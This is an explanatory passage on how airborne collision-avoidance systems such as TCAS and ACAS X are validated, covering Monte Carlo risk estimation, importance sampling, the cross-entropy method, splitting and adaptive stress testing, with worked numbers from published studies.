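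CAVEAT, a simulator that the Dutch aerospace centre NLR and the company everis built for EUROCONTROL, can replace these fixed values with random ones. In each run, it randomly draws the errors in measured altitude, distance and bearing, the pilot's delay, the strength of the manoeuvre and whether the pilot responds at all. Repeating an encounter many times in this way is a form of Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates a probability from how often an outcome occurs.

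*Modeling and simulation of intrinsic uncertainties in validation of collision avoidance systems* (Stroeve, Blom and colleagues, 2020) applied this to two encounters, with 10,000 runs for each combination of settings. In one, two aircraft on crossing paths at the same altitude would have collided without advice. With perfect sensors and standard pilots, TCAS separated them by 900 ft and ACAS Xa by 1,200 ft. With sensor errors and an 80% chance that each pilot obeyed each RA, 0.58% of the TCAS runs and 1.14% of the ACAS Xa runs ended in an NMAC. ACAS Xa still produced the larger average separation, so comparing only the averages would have missed that its NMAC rate was about twice as high.

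Stroeve then extended the method to sets of 50,000 encounters, with 20 runs of each encounter whenever the settings included random values. The table shows how many NMACs remained per 10,000 encounters that would all have ended in an NMAC without advice. "Manoeuvring" encounters include both turns and changes in vertical speed. All rows except the first include sensor errors.

| Pilots | TCAS, straight | ACAS Xa, straight | TCAS, manoeuvring | ACAS Xa, manoeuvring |
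|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with perfect sensors | 0 | 0 | 31 | 20 |
| Standard | 0 | 0 | 39 | 34 |
| Always respond, with varying delay and strength | 0.2 | 0 | 46 | 49 |
| 10% ignore the first RA but may obey later ones | 12 | 14 | 76 | 95 |
| 10% ignore every RA | 111 | 103 | 195 | 211 |

Pilot performance usually had the largest effect, followed by the type of encounter and then sensor errors. It mattered far more than the choice between TCAS and ACAS Xa, and it could change which system did better. In manoeuvring encounters, ACAS Xa had fewer NMACs than TCAS with standard pilots but more when pilot performance varied.

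Stroeve drew speeds, turns and climb rates uniformly from set ranges, not from a model of real airspace, placed every encounter at about 12,000 ft, and used a development version of ACAS Xa. These figures therefore do not show which system is safer in service. Using simulated standard pilots and encounters from CREME, EUROCONTROL found 16% to 24% less risk with ACAS Xa than with TCAS.

The size of the pilot effect also depends on how often pilots are assumed to ignore RAs. If each pilot independently has a 10% chance of ignoring every RA in an encounter, both do so in 1% of encounters. That alone leaves 100 NMACs per 10,000 encounters, whatever the system advises. Exactly one pilot ignores the RAs in another 18% of encounters. Separate runs of that case, for TCAS on straight tracks, left 48 NMACs per 10,000, so these encounters add about 9. The total of 109 is close to the 111 in the table.

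Validation studies generally simulate one set of encounters in which both pilots obey and another in which one does not, then take a weighted average of the two. They leave out encounters in which neither pilot obeys, which by the same arithmetic account for about nine-tenths of the remaining risk in this example. The true share depends on whether pilots ignore RAs independently of each other and on how often they ignore them. The evidence on how often pilots ignore RAs varies widely.

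Pilot delays also matter. Stroeve describes an encounter with ACAS Xa in which the aircraft passed 450 ft apart vertically when one pilot ignored the advice, but had an NMAC when that pilot responded late. The slow pilot had just begun to level off when the system reversed its advice, and the other aircraft was already climbing. A study that simulated only standard pilots and pilots who never respond would miss this failure.

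### When a small error changes the advice

Validation studies also tend to add altimeter errors after the simulation. Analysts run the encounter with perfect altitude readings, take the final vertical distance, and calculate the chance that a typical error would bring it below 100 ft. This assumes that a 50 ft error changes that distance by about 50 ft.

The assumption fails when the error changes the system's advice. In one of Stroeve's encounters, with TCAS and only one pilot responding, small sensor errors determined whether that pilot was instructed to climb or to descend faster. One run ended with the aircraft 1,380 ft apart vertically, and another with 53 ft between them. Of the 20 runs, 13 ended in an NMAC.

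Stroeve compared the shortcut with simulations that included altimeter errors from the start. Wherever there were enough NMACs to compare, the shortcut gave lower risk estimates, by 5% to 7% for TCAS and 9% to 39% for ACAS Xa. The 39% gap occurred where little risk remained, with 40 NMACs per million encounters using the shortcut and 66 without it. A possible but untested explanation is that designers adjusted the costs in ACAS Xa using simulations that relied on the shortcut, so the system performs best under that method.

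Stroeve argues that the models used for approval should differ from those used in design, because otherwise a mistake shared by both would go unnoticed. CREME only partly meets this condition, because it uses European data but keeps much of the US model's structure.

In its own validation of ACAS Xa, EUROCONTROL used CAVEAT with fixed pilot responses and added altimeter errors afterwards. To estimate risk, it ran about 140 million combinations of encounters and system behaviour, which took about three months on cloud computers. Running each combination 20 times would take five years at the same speed, so analysts who want to vary pilot responses and sensor errors randomly need more computing power or fewer encounters.

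## How is a very small risk measured by simulation?

The rarer the failure, the more simulated encounters an analyst needs. If a collision-avoidance system fails in one encounter in 1,000, a million simulated encounters will contain about 1,000 failures, which is enough to estimate the rate well. If it fails in one in a billion, a million encounters will almost certainly contain none. Analysts can then either run far more encounters or simulate dangerous ones more often than they would occur and correct the estimate for the difference.

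### How many runs plain sampling needs

In plain Monte Carlo simulation, analysts draw each kind of encounter as often as it occurs in the encounter model. Suppose each run fails with probability p, independently of the others. The estimate of p is the number of failures divided by the number of runs, n. Score each run as 1 if it fails and 0 if it does not. This score has a variance of p(1 − p), and averaging over n independent runs divides the variance by n. The standard error, which is the typical size of the random error in the estimate, is the square root of the result:

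standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Dividing by p gives the relative error. For a rare failure, 1 − p is almost exactly 1, so

relative error ≈ 1 / √(n × p)

Since n × p is the expected number of failures, the precision of the estimate depends on how many failures the simulation produces. A hundred failures give a relative error of 10%, and 10,000 give 1%. For a probability of one in a billion, 100 failures require about 100 billion runs. Katz and colleagues say that measuring such a probability requires billions of encounters, but four billion would produce only about four failures and a relative error of 50%.

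Detailed simulators are too slow for this. Stroeve's simulations for *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?* took 20 minutes per 50,000 runs with ACAS Xa on a desktop computer using eight cores. At that speed, 100 billion runs would take about 76 years.

The formula also requires independent runs. Stroeve ran each of 50,000 encounters 20 times and calculated the error as if all million runs were independent, but repeats of the same encounter tend to end alike. If they always ended alike, the million runs would give no more information than 50,000, and the true error would be √20, or about 4.5, times the calculated one. The true error is between the calculated value and about 4.5 times that value.

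### When no run fails

If no simulation run fails, the estimated failure probability is zero, but the true probability p could be higher. The chance of n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np) when p is small. This falls below 5% when p exceeds about 3/n, so 3/n is the approximate 95% upper confidence limit on p. The same rule gives an upper limit on a driverless car's failure rate per mile after n miles without a failure.

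With perfect sensors and standard pilots, ACAS Xa had no near mid-air collisions (NMACs) in Stroeve's 50,000 simulated runs of aircraft on straight tracks. The calculated upper limit on the risk of an NMAC is therefore 60 in a million runs. A million runs with sensor errors also produced no NMACs, so the limit for those conditions is 3 in a million.

The limit is much looser for parts of a system that have had less testing. EUROCONTROL simulated how ACAS Xa chooses advisories in encounters representing about 30 billion flight hours. The validation of its tracking software relied on tens of thousands of hours, often from flight trials. If that were 30,000 hours, a type of fault that never appeared in them could still occur as often as once in 10,000 hours. EUROCONTROL mentions that careful validation missed two recent faults in the surveillance functions of TCAS equipment. Finding and correcting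 them took more than a year.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes failures common in the simulation and then gives each one less weight. Let f(x) be the probability of encounter x in the encounter model, and let I(x) be 1 if the system fails in that encounter and 0 if it does not. The analyst draws encounters with different probabilities, g(x). Multiplying and dividing by g(x) leaves the failure probability unchanged:

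p = Σ I(x) f(x) = Σ I(x) × [f(x) / g(x)] × g(x)

The right-hand side is an average over encounters drawn from g, in which each failure counts as its weight, w(x) = f(x)/g(x), instead of 1. The estimate of p is the sum of the weights of the failed runs, divided by n.

Suppose a type of encounter makes up one in 1,000 encounters, but the analyst draws it in half of the runs. Its weight is 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. If 50 of 1,000 runs are failures of this type, the estimated probability of such a failure is 50 × 0.002 / 1,000, or one in 10,000. The correction works only if g(x) is above zero wherever a failure is possible, because weighting cannot account for encounters that the analyst never draws.

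A simple example with one random quantity shows how much the method saves. Suppose a disturbance, such as a gust, follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1), and the system fails when the disturbance exceeds 4. The failure probability is 3.17 in 100,000. A thousand plain draws would have a 97% chance of containing no failures.

Now move the centre of the bell curve to 4, so that about half of the draws are failures. The ratio of the two curves gives the weight:

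w(x) = e^(−x²/2) / e^(−(x−4)²/2) = e^(8 − 4x)

A draw of 4 has a weight of about 1/3,000, and a draw of 5 about 1/163,000. The remaining error comes from this variation in the weights. The squared weight averages about 5.5 times p² over all draws, counting the harmless ones as zero. The relative error over n runs is therefore √((5.5 − 1)/n), which is about 7% for 1,000 runs. Plain sampling needs about seven million runs to reach the same accuracy.

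Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar (2009), in *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1*, applied the method to aircraft encounters. They first drew a million encounters by plain random sampling and looked at those in which the previous version, 7.0, failed against an intruder without TCAS. In most of these, the aircraft would have passed very close even without any advice. They then drew 500,000 encounters for the main study. The planned horizontal distance was under 500 ft in 95% of them, and the planned vertical distance was under 100 ft in nearly half. As a check, they estimated the probability of an NMAC without TCAS from each sample and got about 0.003 per encounter both times.

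### How a poor choice can hide failures

Suppose the system in the bell-curve example also fails when the disturbance is below −4. The true failure probability is then twice as high, 6.33 in 100,000. But −4 is eight standard deviations from the new centre, so almost certainly none of the 1,000 draws would fall below it. The analyst would report about 3.17 in 100,000 with a relative error of 7%, and would miss half of the risk.

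The method is still mathematically unbiased. About one draw in 1.6 quadrillion would fall below −4 and carry a weight of more than 26 billion, and such draws would correct the average. In any realistic number of runs, the calculated error does not reveal the problem, because it is computed from the same draws that missed the failures.

One protection is to take some of the draws from the original distribution. If 10% come from there, no weight can exceed 10. These plain draws also limit how much risk the analyst could have missed. For example, if 100,000 of them include no failures outside the known region, such failures have a total probability of at most about 3 in 100,000, which is still nearly as large as the risk the analyst has found.

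The TCAS study had a similar weakness. Only 0.1% of the draws, about 500 encounters, had a planned vertical distance above 900 ft. A fault that affected one in 1,000 of these would have had a 61% chance of never appearing. Espindle and colleagues chose their distribution from the failures of version 7.0, which is a good guide to version 7.1 only if the two fail in similar encounters. MIT Lincoln Laboratory also tested the changes on more than eight million encounters derived from recorded US tracks, which gives some protection because those encounters did not depend on the choice of distribution.

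### The cross-entropy method

The ideal sampling distribution would produce only failures, in proportion to how often each occurs. Every weight would then equal p, so a single run would give p exactly. Building it would require knowing p and every failure in advance, but a computer can search for a close approximation.

The cross-entropy method does this in rounds. The analyst chooses a family of distributions, such as bell curves with an adjustable centre. Cross-entropy measures how badly a distribution matches the ideal one, and the computer looks for the member of the family with the lowest value. For bell curves of fixed width, the best centre is the weighted average of the draws that failed.

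The first round usually contains no failures, so the computer starts with an easier target. It takes the worst 10% of the draws, moves the centre to their weighted average, and draws again. In the example with failures above 4, the rounds would typically go like this:

| Round | Centre of the draws | Target | New centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Above 1.28 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 1.75 | Above 3.04 | 3.32 |
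| 3 | 3.32 | Above 4 | 4.23 |

In the third round, more than 10% of the draws are above 4, so the computer can use the real failure threshold. The three rounds of 1,000 runs each, plus another 1,000 for the final estimate, make 4,000 runs in total. The relative error is again about 7%, without anyone having to guess that 4 was a good centre.

The method can still miss failures. If the system fails both above 4 and below −4, a single bell curve of this width cannot cover both regions. Successive rounds may move the curve towards one region and miss the other, or leave it between them, covering neither. A combination of several bell curves can cover both, but only if the early rounds include draws that lead towards each region.

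### Splitting a rare event into stages

Importance sampling and the cross-entropy method speed up the search for rare events but, as Lee and colleagues point out, do not use the fact that an encounter develops step by step. Splitting does. The analyst defines a series of stages that lead to the failure, such as two aircraft coming within a mile, then half a mile, then 500 ft. The failure probability is the product of the probabilities of reaching each stage from the one before:

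p = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2 | stage 1) × P(stage 3 | stage 2) × …

The computer simulates the first stage and saves the runs that reach it. It then restarts from those runs to estimate the probability of reaching the next stage, and repeats this for each later stage. If nine stages each have a probability of 0.1, the overall probability is their product, one in a billion. In the ideal case, 10,000 runs per stage give a relative error of about 9%, so 90,000 short runs match the accuracy of more than 100 billion complete ones. Real gains are smaller because many restarted runs share the same history.

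Thipphavong's *Accelerated Monte Carlo Simulation for Safety Analysis of the Advanced Airspace Concept* applies a related method to a proposed automated air traffic control system. Its stages are failures of successive layers of protection. In one sequence, the ground system cannot locate an aircraft, and then TCAS and the pilots fail to prevent an NMAC. Thipphavong simulated the first failure, saved the cases in which it occurred, and used them as starting points for simulating the second. Nine small simulations covered all five sequences that could lead to an NMAC.

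Ten billion runs of plain simulation of the same system took 15.7 hours and produced 262 NMACs. The staged method took about 7% of that time, and its estimate corresponds to 291 NMACs. A count of 262 has a standard error of about 16, so the gap of 29 could easily be due to chance. In the staged results, 93% of the risk came from sequences in which the ground system could not locate an aircraft.

A staged estimate omits any route to failure that bypasses the chosen stages. Thipphavong also assumed that components fail independently. Both the staged and plain simulations relied on this assumption, so their agreement is not evidence for it.

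### The measured risk with TCAS

Besides the better reversal logic, version 7.1 of TCAS replaced the instruction "adjust vertical speed", which some pilots had followed in the wrong direction, with "level off". Espindle and colleagues calculated its risk ratio with the 500,000 weighted encounters, based on US traffic. They compared their results with earlier ones from a European model older than CREME, which included only the change to reversals:

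| Situation | US encounters | European encounters |
|---|---|---|
| Both pilots follow their RAs | 1.59% | 2.0% |
| One of the two pilots ignores the RAs | 9.61% | 20.2% |
| The intruder has no TCAS | 12.29% | 22.1% |

For the US encounters, a pilot who ignores resolution advisories makes the risk ratio six times as high. The induced part rises from 0.31% to 4.27%, because one aircraft is then manoeuvring as if the other will move the opposite way.

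Version 7.0 had only slightly higher ratios on the same encounters, at 1.61%, 9.85% and 12.46%. Differences this small can be measured because running both versions on identical encounters removes most of the random error. The two versions usually produce the same result, so only the encounters in which they differ affect the comparison. With both pilots responding, the upgrade would prevent 11.8 NMACs per billion flight hours and cause 0.67. Detecting that difference at two standard errors would take roughly 850 million encounters for each version with separate plain samples, or about seven million with a shared plain sample. Importance sampling reduces the number further.

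The US and European ratios differ partly because the aircraft behave differently. Between 60% and 75% of aircraft in the US encounters are in level flight, depending on altitude, compared with 35% to 55% in the European encounters. TCAS predicts an intruder's altitude less accurately when the intruder is changing its vertical speed. Against intruders without TCAS, version 7.0 had a risk ratio of 10.8% if the intruder was level and 16.1% if it was not.

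If only 35% of the US intruders had been level, those two figures would give an overall ratio of about 0.35 × 10.8% + 0.65 × 16.1%, or 14.2%. The European figure for version 7.0 is 23.1%, so by this rough estimate the share of level flight accounts for less than a fifth of the gap. Espindle and colleagues also mention differences in air traffic control procedures, in the mix of airport and en-route traffic, and in how analysts built the two models.

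When both pilots follow version 7.1, the US model has a lower risk ratio than the European model but about six times as many NMACs per flight hour, because its encounters are more frequent. It has one encounter every 61 flight hours, compared with one every 430 in the European model. This gives about 0.8 NMACs per million flight hours in the US model and 0.13 in the European one.

All of these ratios assume ideal responses from the pilots who do respond. Katz and colleagues write that TCAS reduces collision risk by a factor of about 62 if both aircraft have it and respond, which matches the 1.61% for version 7.0. In *Studies on the Safety of ACAS II in Europe*, Arino, Carpenter and colleagues (2002) found a factor of only about three for European airspace as a whole, in a calculation that included aircraft without TCAS and pilots who responded slowly or not at all. They estimated that a pilot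 who always responds slowly could cut collision risk by a factor of more than two and a half by responding accurately.

### ACAS Xa compared with TCAS

The 16% to 24% reduction in risk that EUROCONTROL found with ACAS Xa applies when both pilots follow their RAs. When one pilot ignored them, the risk was about 47% lower with ACAS Xa than with TCAS. TCAS did better in one altitude band, from 5,000 to 13,500 ft, when both aircraft were equipped and both pilots responded, but the difference was about a tenth of the overall benefit from ACAS Xa.

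The Federal Aviation Administration also compared the two systems on many sets of encounters. Stroeve, Blom and colleagues (2019) write in *Development of a Collision Avoidance Validation and Evaluation Tool (CAVEAT)* that the agency's report generally shows fewer NMACs with ACAS Xa but gives little detail about the sensor errors and pilot responses in the simulations. They add that the choice of encounters largely determines the statistics in such reports.

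Stroeve's later simulations show how strong that effect can be. The table gives the number of NMACs per 10,000 encounters that would all have ended in one without advice, including sensor errors. The percentages are recalculated from his published probabilities:

| Encounters | Pilots responding | TCAS | ACAS Xa | Change with ACAS Xa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight tracks | Both | 0.01 | 0 | Too few to compare |
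| Turns only | Both | 20.8 | 0.5 | −98% |
| Changes in vertical speed only | Both | 18.0 | 16.0 | −11% |
| Turns and changes in vertical speed | Both | 39.3 | 34.3 | −13% |
| Straight tracks | One | 47.8 | 22.4 | −53% |
| Turns only | One | 106 | 103 | −3% |
| Changes in vertical speed only | One | 213 | 153 | −28% |
| Turns and changes in vertical speed | One | 333 | 398 | +20% |

The 98% reduction comes from how the systems respond to turns. In one of Stroeve's encounters, a climbing aircraft turned right while a level one turned left. TCAS issued its first RAs about five seconds before the closest approach, too late to help. ACAS Xa issued its first level-off RA to the climbing aircraft 27 seconds before the closest approach, and the two aircraft passed 456 ft apart vertically.

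An overall result is an average of such rows, so it depends on how common each type of encounter is. When one pilot responds and 10% of encounters include both turns and changes in vertical speed, with the rest on straight tracks, ACAS Xa has 21% fewer NMACs than TCAS. When half of the encounters include those maneuvers, ACAS Xa has 10% more. This difference comes entirely from the mix of encounters, so more runs could make both percentages very precise without removing it.

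Some encounter sets are deliberately difficult. For ACAS Xa, the SESAR Joint Undertaking used two general European sets and a special set of encounters resembling the Überlingen collision. A special set can reveal a weakness in that type of encounter, but it cannot be used to estimate the risk for the whole airspace without weights for how often such encounters occur.

### Why a precise estimate can still be wrong

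The standard error measures how much the estimate would vary if the analyst repeated the simulation with new random draws from the same model. It does not include error caused by mistakes in the model, because every repetition would contain the same mistakes.

Adding altimeter errors after the simulation, a shortcut that Stroeve tested, is one such mistake. In encounters where only vertical speed changed, a million runs that included the errors from the start gave 16.0 NMACs per 10,000 for ACAS Xa (95% interval 15.2 to 16.8). Another million runs with the shortcut gave 13.8. More runs would reduce the random error in each figure but would not make the two converge.

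Uncertainty about how often pilots respond has a larger effect. Stroeve cites a European analysis of 1,176 RAs, in which pilots ignored or opposed about 10% of initial RAs. He also cites radar data from around 20 large US airports, where pilots followed only 62% of "climb" and "descend" RAs, excluding parallel approaches. With the US results for TCAS 7.1, the usual weighted average gives a risk ratio of 0.9 × 1.59% + 0.1 × 9.61%, or 2.4%, at a 90% response rate, and 4.6% at a 62% response rate.

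## How are the most likely failures found?

A risk ratio measures how often a collision-avoidance system fails, but developers need to see the failures themselves to improve the system. Falsification is the deliberate search for failures in a simulator. If the search can choose any events, it will nearly always find a failure, because an intruder that swerves late enough will hit any aircraft. Most of the failures it finds will be too improbable to matter.

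Adaptive stress testing (AST) looks for the most probable sequence of events that ends in a failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2015) first applied it to a prototype of ACAS X, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was then developing.

### The objective

AST divides an encounter into steps of one second. At step t the simulation is in a state s_t, which covers both the aircraft and the collision-avoidance system. A disturbance x_t then occurs. This is everything random in that second, such as a gust or a pilot's decision to turn, and the simulator's model gives its probability, p(x_t | s_t). The starting state and the disturbances together determine the whole encounter. AST looks for the disturbances that

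maximise p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × p(x₂ | s₂) × …, subject to the encounter ending in a failure.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that in each second an intruder holds its course with probability 0.9, turns towards the aircraft with probability 0.08, or dives at it with probability 0.02. Over three seconds, two turns or one dive is enough to cause a near mid-air collision. A sequence of two turns and one steady second has a probability of 0.9 × 0.08 × 0.08, or about 0.6%. A sequence of one dive and two steady seconds has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.02, or about 1.6%, so adaptive stress testing (AST) should return the dive. A search for any failure might instead return three dives in a row, which has a probability of eight in a million.

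The ranking depends on the model's probabilities, including how conditions in one second affect those in the next. Suppose a strong gust has a 1% chance of occurring in any second, and a failure requires a gust lasting ten seconds. If the model treats each second as independent, the probability is 0.01¹⁰, and AST would rank almost any other failure above this one. If a gust instead has a 90% chance of continuing into the next second, the probability is 0.01 × 0.9⁹, or about 0.4%. Modellers can represent this persistence by including the current wind in the state.

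### The three-part reward

AST finds the sequence by reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm tries many series of choices, receives a number called a reward after each choice, and gradually favours the choices that lead to the highest total. Here the choices are the disturbances. Lee and colleagues use three rewards:

- At each step before the end, the reward is the logarithm of the disturbance's probability.
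- If the run ends in a failure, the reward is a fixed bonus.
- If the run ends safely, the reward is minus the miss distance, a measure of how far the run was from a failure.

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so among runs that fail, the one with the highest total is also the most probable.

The original version scored a failure as zero and a safe run as minus infinity, without accounting for miss distance. This matches the objective exactly, but all safe runs score the same, so the algorithm searches at random until it happens to find a failure. Adding the miss distance lets the algorithm rank a run in which the aircraft passed 200 ft apart as more promising than one in which they passed a mile apart.

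If the penalty for a safe run is based on distance instead of being minus infinity, a safe run can score higher than a failure. Suppose a near miss scores −15 for likelihood and −110 for distance, a total of −125. A failure that requires much less probable events scores −150 for likelihood. Without a bonus for failures, the algorithm would return the near miss. A bonus of 1,000 raises the failure's score to 850, so the algorithm returns the failure instead.

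The bonus must therefore exceed the largest possible difference in likelihood score between a failure and a safe run. If the logarithm for a single step can vary by at most 10, the total over 50 steps can vary by at most 500, so any bonus above 500 is enough. If disturbances follow a bell curve, the difference has no limit, because a draw far from the centre can be arbitrarily improbable. With any finite bonus, some failures will then score below a near miss, though these are the least probable failures. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, give failures zero and subtract a large constant from every safe run, which has the same effect.

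The choice of miss distance also matters. The ACAS X experiments used the straight-line distance between the aircraft at their closest point. Lee and colleagues call this a good measure because it reaches its minimum at an NMAC, which is only roughly true. The NMAC region is a flat disc with a radius of 500 ft that extends 100 ft above and below the aircraft. An intruder 450 ft to the side and 50 ft above is inside the region, though it is farther away (453 ft) than an intruder 150 ft directly above, which is outside it.

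Once a run fails, the bonus replaces the distance, so this mismatch cannot make a failure count as safe, but it can misdirect the search before then. A pass 510 ft to the side and 50 ft above is only 10 ft from being an NMAC but scores −512, while the pass 150 ft overhead is 50 ft from being one and scores −150. One remedy is to divide the horizontal distance by 500 and the vertical by 100, then use the larger result as the distance. The two passes then score −1.02 and −1.5, and a pass is an NMAC whenever the larger result is below 1.

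### Searching a sealed program

The FAA supplied ACAS X as a compiled program whose internal state, such as its estimate of the intruder aircraft's position, can't be accessed. A search algorithm normally needs to save a promising simulation state and return to it later, which is impossible when part of that state is hidden.

Lee and colleagues solved this with the simulator's random number generator. A starting number, called the seed, completely determines the generator's output. AST chooses a seed for each second of the encounter, and the simulator uses it to draw the disturbance. AST can then return to a situation by restarting the simulation and replaying the same seeds. Developers can also use the list of seeds to reproduce a failure exactly. The method needs no knowledge of the program's internals, so it can be applied to other sealed systems. Guo, Brittain and Wei (2023), in *Safety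 Validation for Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Aircraft Separation Assurance*, applied it to a neural network that keeps aircraft apart, and *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes the method for ships.

The algorithm that picks the seeds is Monte Carlo tree search. The root of the tree is the start of the encounter, and each branch is a seed. Every iteration simulates one encounter from start to finish:

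1. From the root, the algorithm follows branches it has already tried, or sometimes adds a new random seed.
2. When it reaches a situation that is not yet in the tree, it adds it.
3. It completes the encounter with random seeds.
4. It uses the total reward to update the average score of every branch it followed.

To choose between existing branches, it takes the one with the highest value of

Q + c × √(ln N / n)

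where Q is the branch's average score, N is the number of visits to the situation, n is the number of times the algorithm has tried this branch, and c sets how much it explores. Lee and colleagues set c to 100. Suppose that after 1,000 visits one branch has an average of −400 from 100 tries and another has −450 from 4 tries. The first gets −400 + 26 = −374 and the second −450 + 131 = −319, so the algorithm tries the second again. A very large failure bonus would swamp this exploration term, and the search would tend to stay near the first failure it found.

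A further rule limits the number of seeds tried from a situation to about 0.5 × N^0.85, where N is the number of visits to that situation. After 2,000 visits, the root has roughly 320 seeds, with about six tries each. Without a limit, the algorithm would keep trying new seeds and never identify the good ones.

Adjacent seeds, such as 5,000 and 5,001, may produce completely different disturbances, so the algorithm cannot make a promising turn slightly tighter. It can only keep the turn and draw new disturbances for the seconds that follow.

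### Failures with two aircraft

Lee and colleagues drew 100 two-aircraft starting situations from MIT Lincoln Laboratory's correlated encounter model and ran 2,000 iterations on each. Both aircraft carried the ACAS X prototype and had perfect sensors. The pilots always followed resolution advisories (RAs), responding to the first after five seconds and to later ones after three. The only random element was how the pilots would have flown without an RA.

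AST found an NMAC from 18 of the 100 starts, while plain random sampling found none in the same computing time. At least 18 of the starts could therefore lead to an NMAC under this model. The 18% is not a failure rate, because AST chose the disturbances that were worst for the system.

The team sorted the failures by hand. In several, the aircraft crossed in altitude after a resolution advisory but before the pilot had begun to respond. In one of these, the pilot was above the intruder when told to climb, but had dropped below it by the time the climb began, and so climbed toward it. ACAS X reversed its advice, but the pilot's delay in responding again left too little time. In another failure, one aircraft turned at about one and a half times the standard rate while the other descended fast, so the time to closest approach shrank abruptly.

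In some failures, pilots manoeuvred hard in the wrong direction during the five seconds before they responded. ACAS X resolved most encounters of this kind, and failed mainly when the opposing manoeuvre was very aggressive. In other failures, two aircraft were flying level at different altitudes when one suddenly accelerated towards the other just before they passed. These are probably even rarer than in the model, because real pilots would first have received a traffic advisory, whose effect the simulator did not represent.

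Most of the failures had more than one cause. In the encounter with the mistimed climb, the aircraft were also turning towards each other, and one had changed its vertical speed twice before the resolution advisory (RA). The turns left little time to recover, and a designer who looked only at altitude crossings would miss them.

### Failures with three aircraft

In the three-aircraft encounters, the aircraft started evenly spaced on a circle and headed for its centre, which they would reach after about 40 seconds. AST found NMACs from 25 of 100 starts, with half as many iterations per start. The 25 is not comparable with the earlier 18 because these geometries were artificial and deliberately difficult.

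The most useful discovery was a coordination failure among three aircraft. Because aircraft coordinate in pairs, one of the three may receive a message from one neighbour not to climb and from the other not to descend. Normally it stays level while the others pass above and below. In the failures that AST found, all three aircraft received conflicting messages and the same vertical instruction, and they converged without gaining any vertical separation. The ACAS X developers already knew that pairwise coordination could cause this, and the ACAS X and TCAS teams were both working on the problem.

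In another encounter, one aircraft had an intruder below it and a second closing from above. Lee and colleagues doubt that any satisfactory advice existed. Such a case shows a limit on what any vertical advice can achieve, but little about the quality of the logic.

### Failures of one system but not the other

Before replacing TCAS, regulators also want to know whether ACAS X fails anywhere that TCAS does not. Differential adaptive stress testing, described by Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, runs two simulations side by side, one with each system, and gives both the same seeds. If A is the system under test and B is the baseline, the total reward is

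bonus if A fails, or −(miss distance of A) if it does not
− bonus if B fails, or +(miss distance of B) if it does not
+ log-likelihood of A's run + log-likelihood of B's run

The algorithm therefore pushes A towards a failure and B away from one. The team added a heavy penalty when pilots accelerated hard against an RA, because the developers already knew about that failure and wanted to see others.

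The reward has a weakness that the single-system version does not, because B's miss distance continues to count after A has failed. With distances in feet, a failure of ACAS X in which TCAS keeps the aircraft 1,100 ft apart scores 100 points more than one in which TCAS keeps them 1,000 ft apart. Those 100 points outweigh any difference in combined likelihood up to a factor of e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³. The algorithm may therefore return a case in which the two systems differ greatly instead of the most probable case in which A fails and B does not. A fixed reward for any safe pass by B would avoid this.

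The two runs may also have different disturbances, even with the same seed, because the aircraft enter different states once the systems give different advice. Developers have to examine each encounter to see whether the advice or the later disturbances caused the outcomes to differ.

The team ran the search from 2,700 starts in each direction, using a later ACAS X prototype and version 7.1 of TCAS, and kept the ten best paths from each start. Each search took three hours on one processor, for a total of 8,100 processor hours in each direction. ACAS X alone failed in 28 paths, and TCAS alone failed in 39. Lee and colleagues find it reassuring that this agrees with random simulations, in which ACAS X was safer overall.

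The agreement is weaker evidence than the totals suggest. Paths from the same start tend to resemble each other, and the 28 came from only 10 starts, compared with 22 starts for the 39. If the starts are independent, the difference between 10 and 22 is about two standard errors. Neither count weights the failures by how often they would occur, so the ratio of 28 to 39 is not a ratio of risks. The individual encounters are more informative:

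| System that fails | Encounter | What goes wrong | What the other system does |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS X | Both aircraft approach each other vertically at over 4,200 ft per minute | They cross before they can level off, and a stronger RA in the same direction then brings them together | TCAS issues no RA, and they miss |
| ACAS X | One aircraft turns while climbing at over 4,800 ft per minute | It cannot level off in time | TCAS advises both aircraft earlier |
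| ACAS X | Both aircraft turn towards each other, then tighten their turns | RAs to cross in altitude come nine seconds before the NMAC | TCAS advises both aircraft earlier |
| TCAS | The aircraft approach at right angles and converge vertically | TCAS advises crossing in altitude, then reverses just before they cross | ACAS X keeps them apart from early on |
| TCAS | The aircraft's paths cross twice | TCAS ends its advice after the first crossing, and its next RAs come too late | ACAS X advises one not to descend |
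| TCAS | The aircraft meet almost head-on at the same altitude | Late RAs and a reversal make them cross in altitude three times | ACAS X advises crossing slightly earlier and does not change its mind |
| TCAS | Both aircraft descend at different rates | TCAS advises crossing after they have already crossed, then reverses | ACAS X advises one not to descend, then to climb |

ACAS X failures mostly occur because the system waits before issuing RAs, which is also why it issues fewer needless ones. TCAS failures mostly involve reversals that take effect after the aircraft have changed places. Better tracking may explain part of the difference. Both systems estimate an intruder's vertical speed from altitude reports in 25 ft steps, but ACAS X uses a more accurate method.

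### What the developers did with the failures

Lee and colleagues reported their findings to the ACAS X developers, who set out to correct the coordination failure. Advising earlier would remedy the failures involving sudden dives and very high vertical speeds, but it would also produce more RAs in ordinary encounters. Lee and colleagues argue for accepting these failures because they are so rare.

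That argument depends on the failures being rare. The team examined all 28 paths on which only ACAS X failed and judged every one to be operationally rare. This is plausible for a climb of 4,800 ft per minute during a turn, but it is an expert judgement, and AST provided no probability to check it against. In one of the failures, it was not clear how the aircraft could have reached their starting positions.

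### Searching over situations

Some searches vary the starting situation and leave later disturbances to chance. In *On the Validation of a UAV Collision Avoidance System*, Zou, Alexander and McDermid (2016) did this for ACAS Xu. The real code was not available, so they wrote their own version of the logic from published reports.

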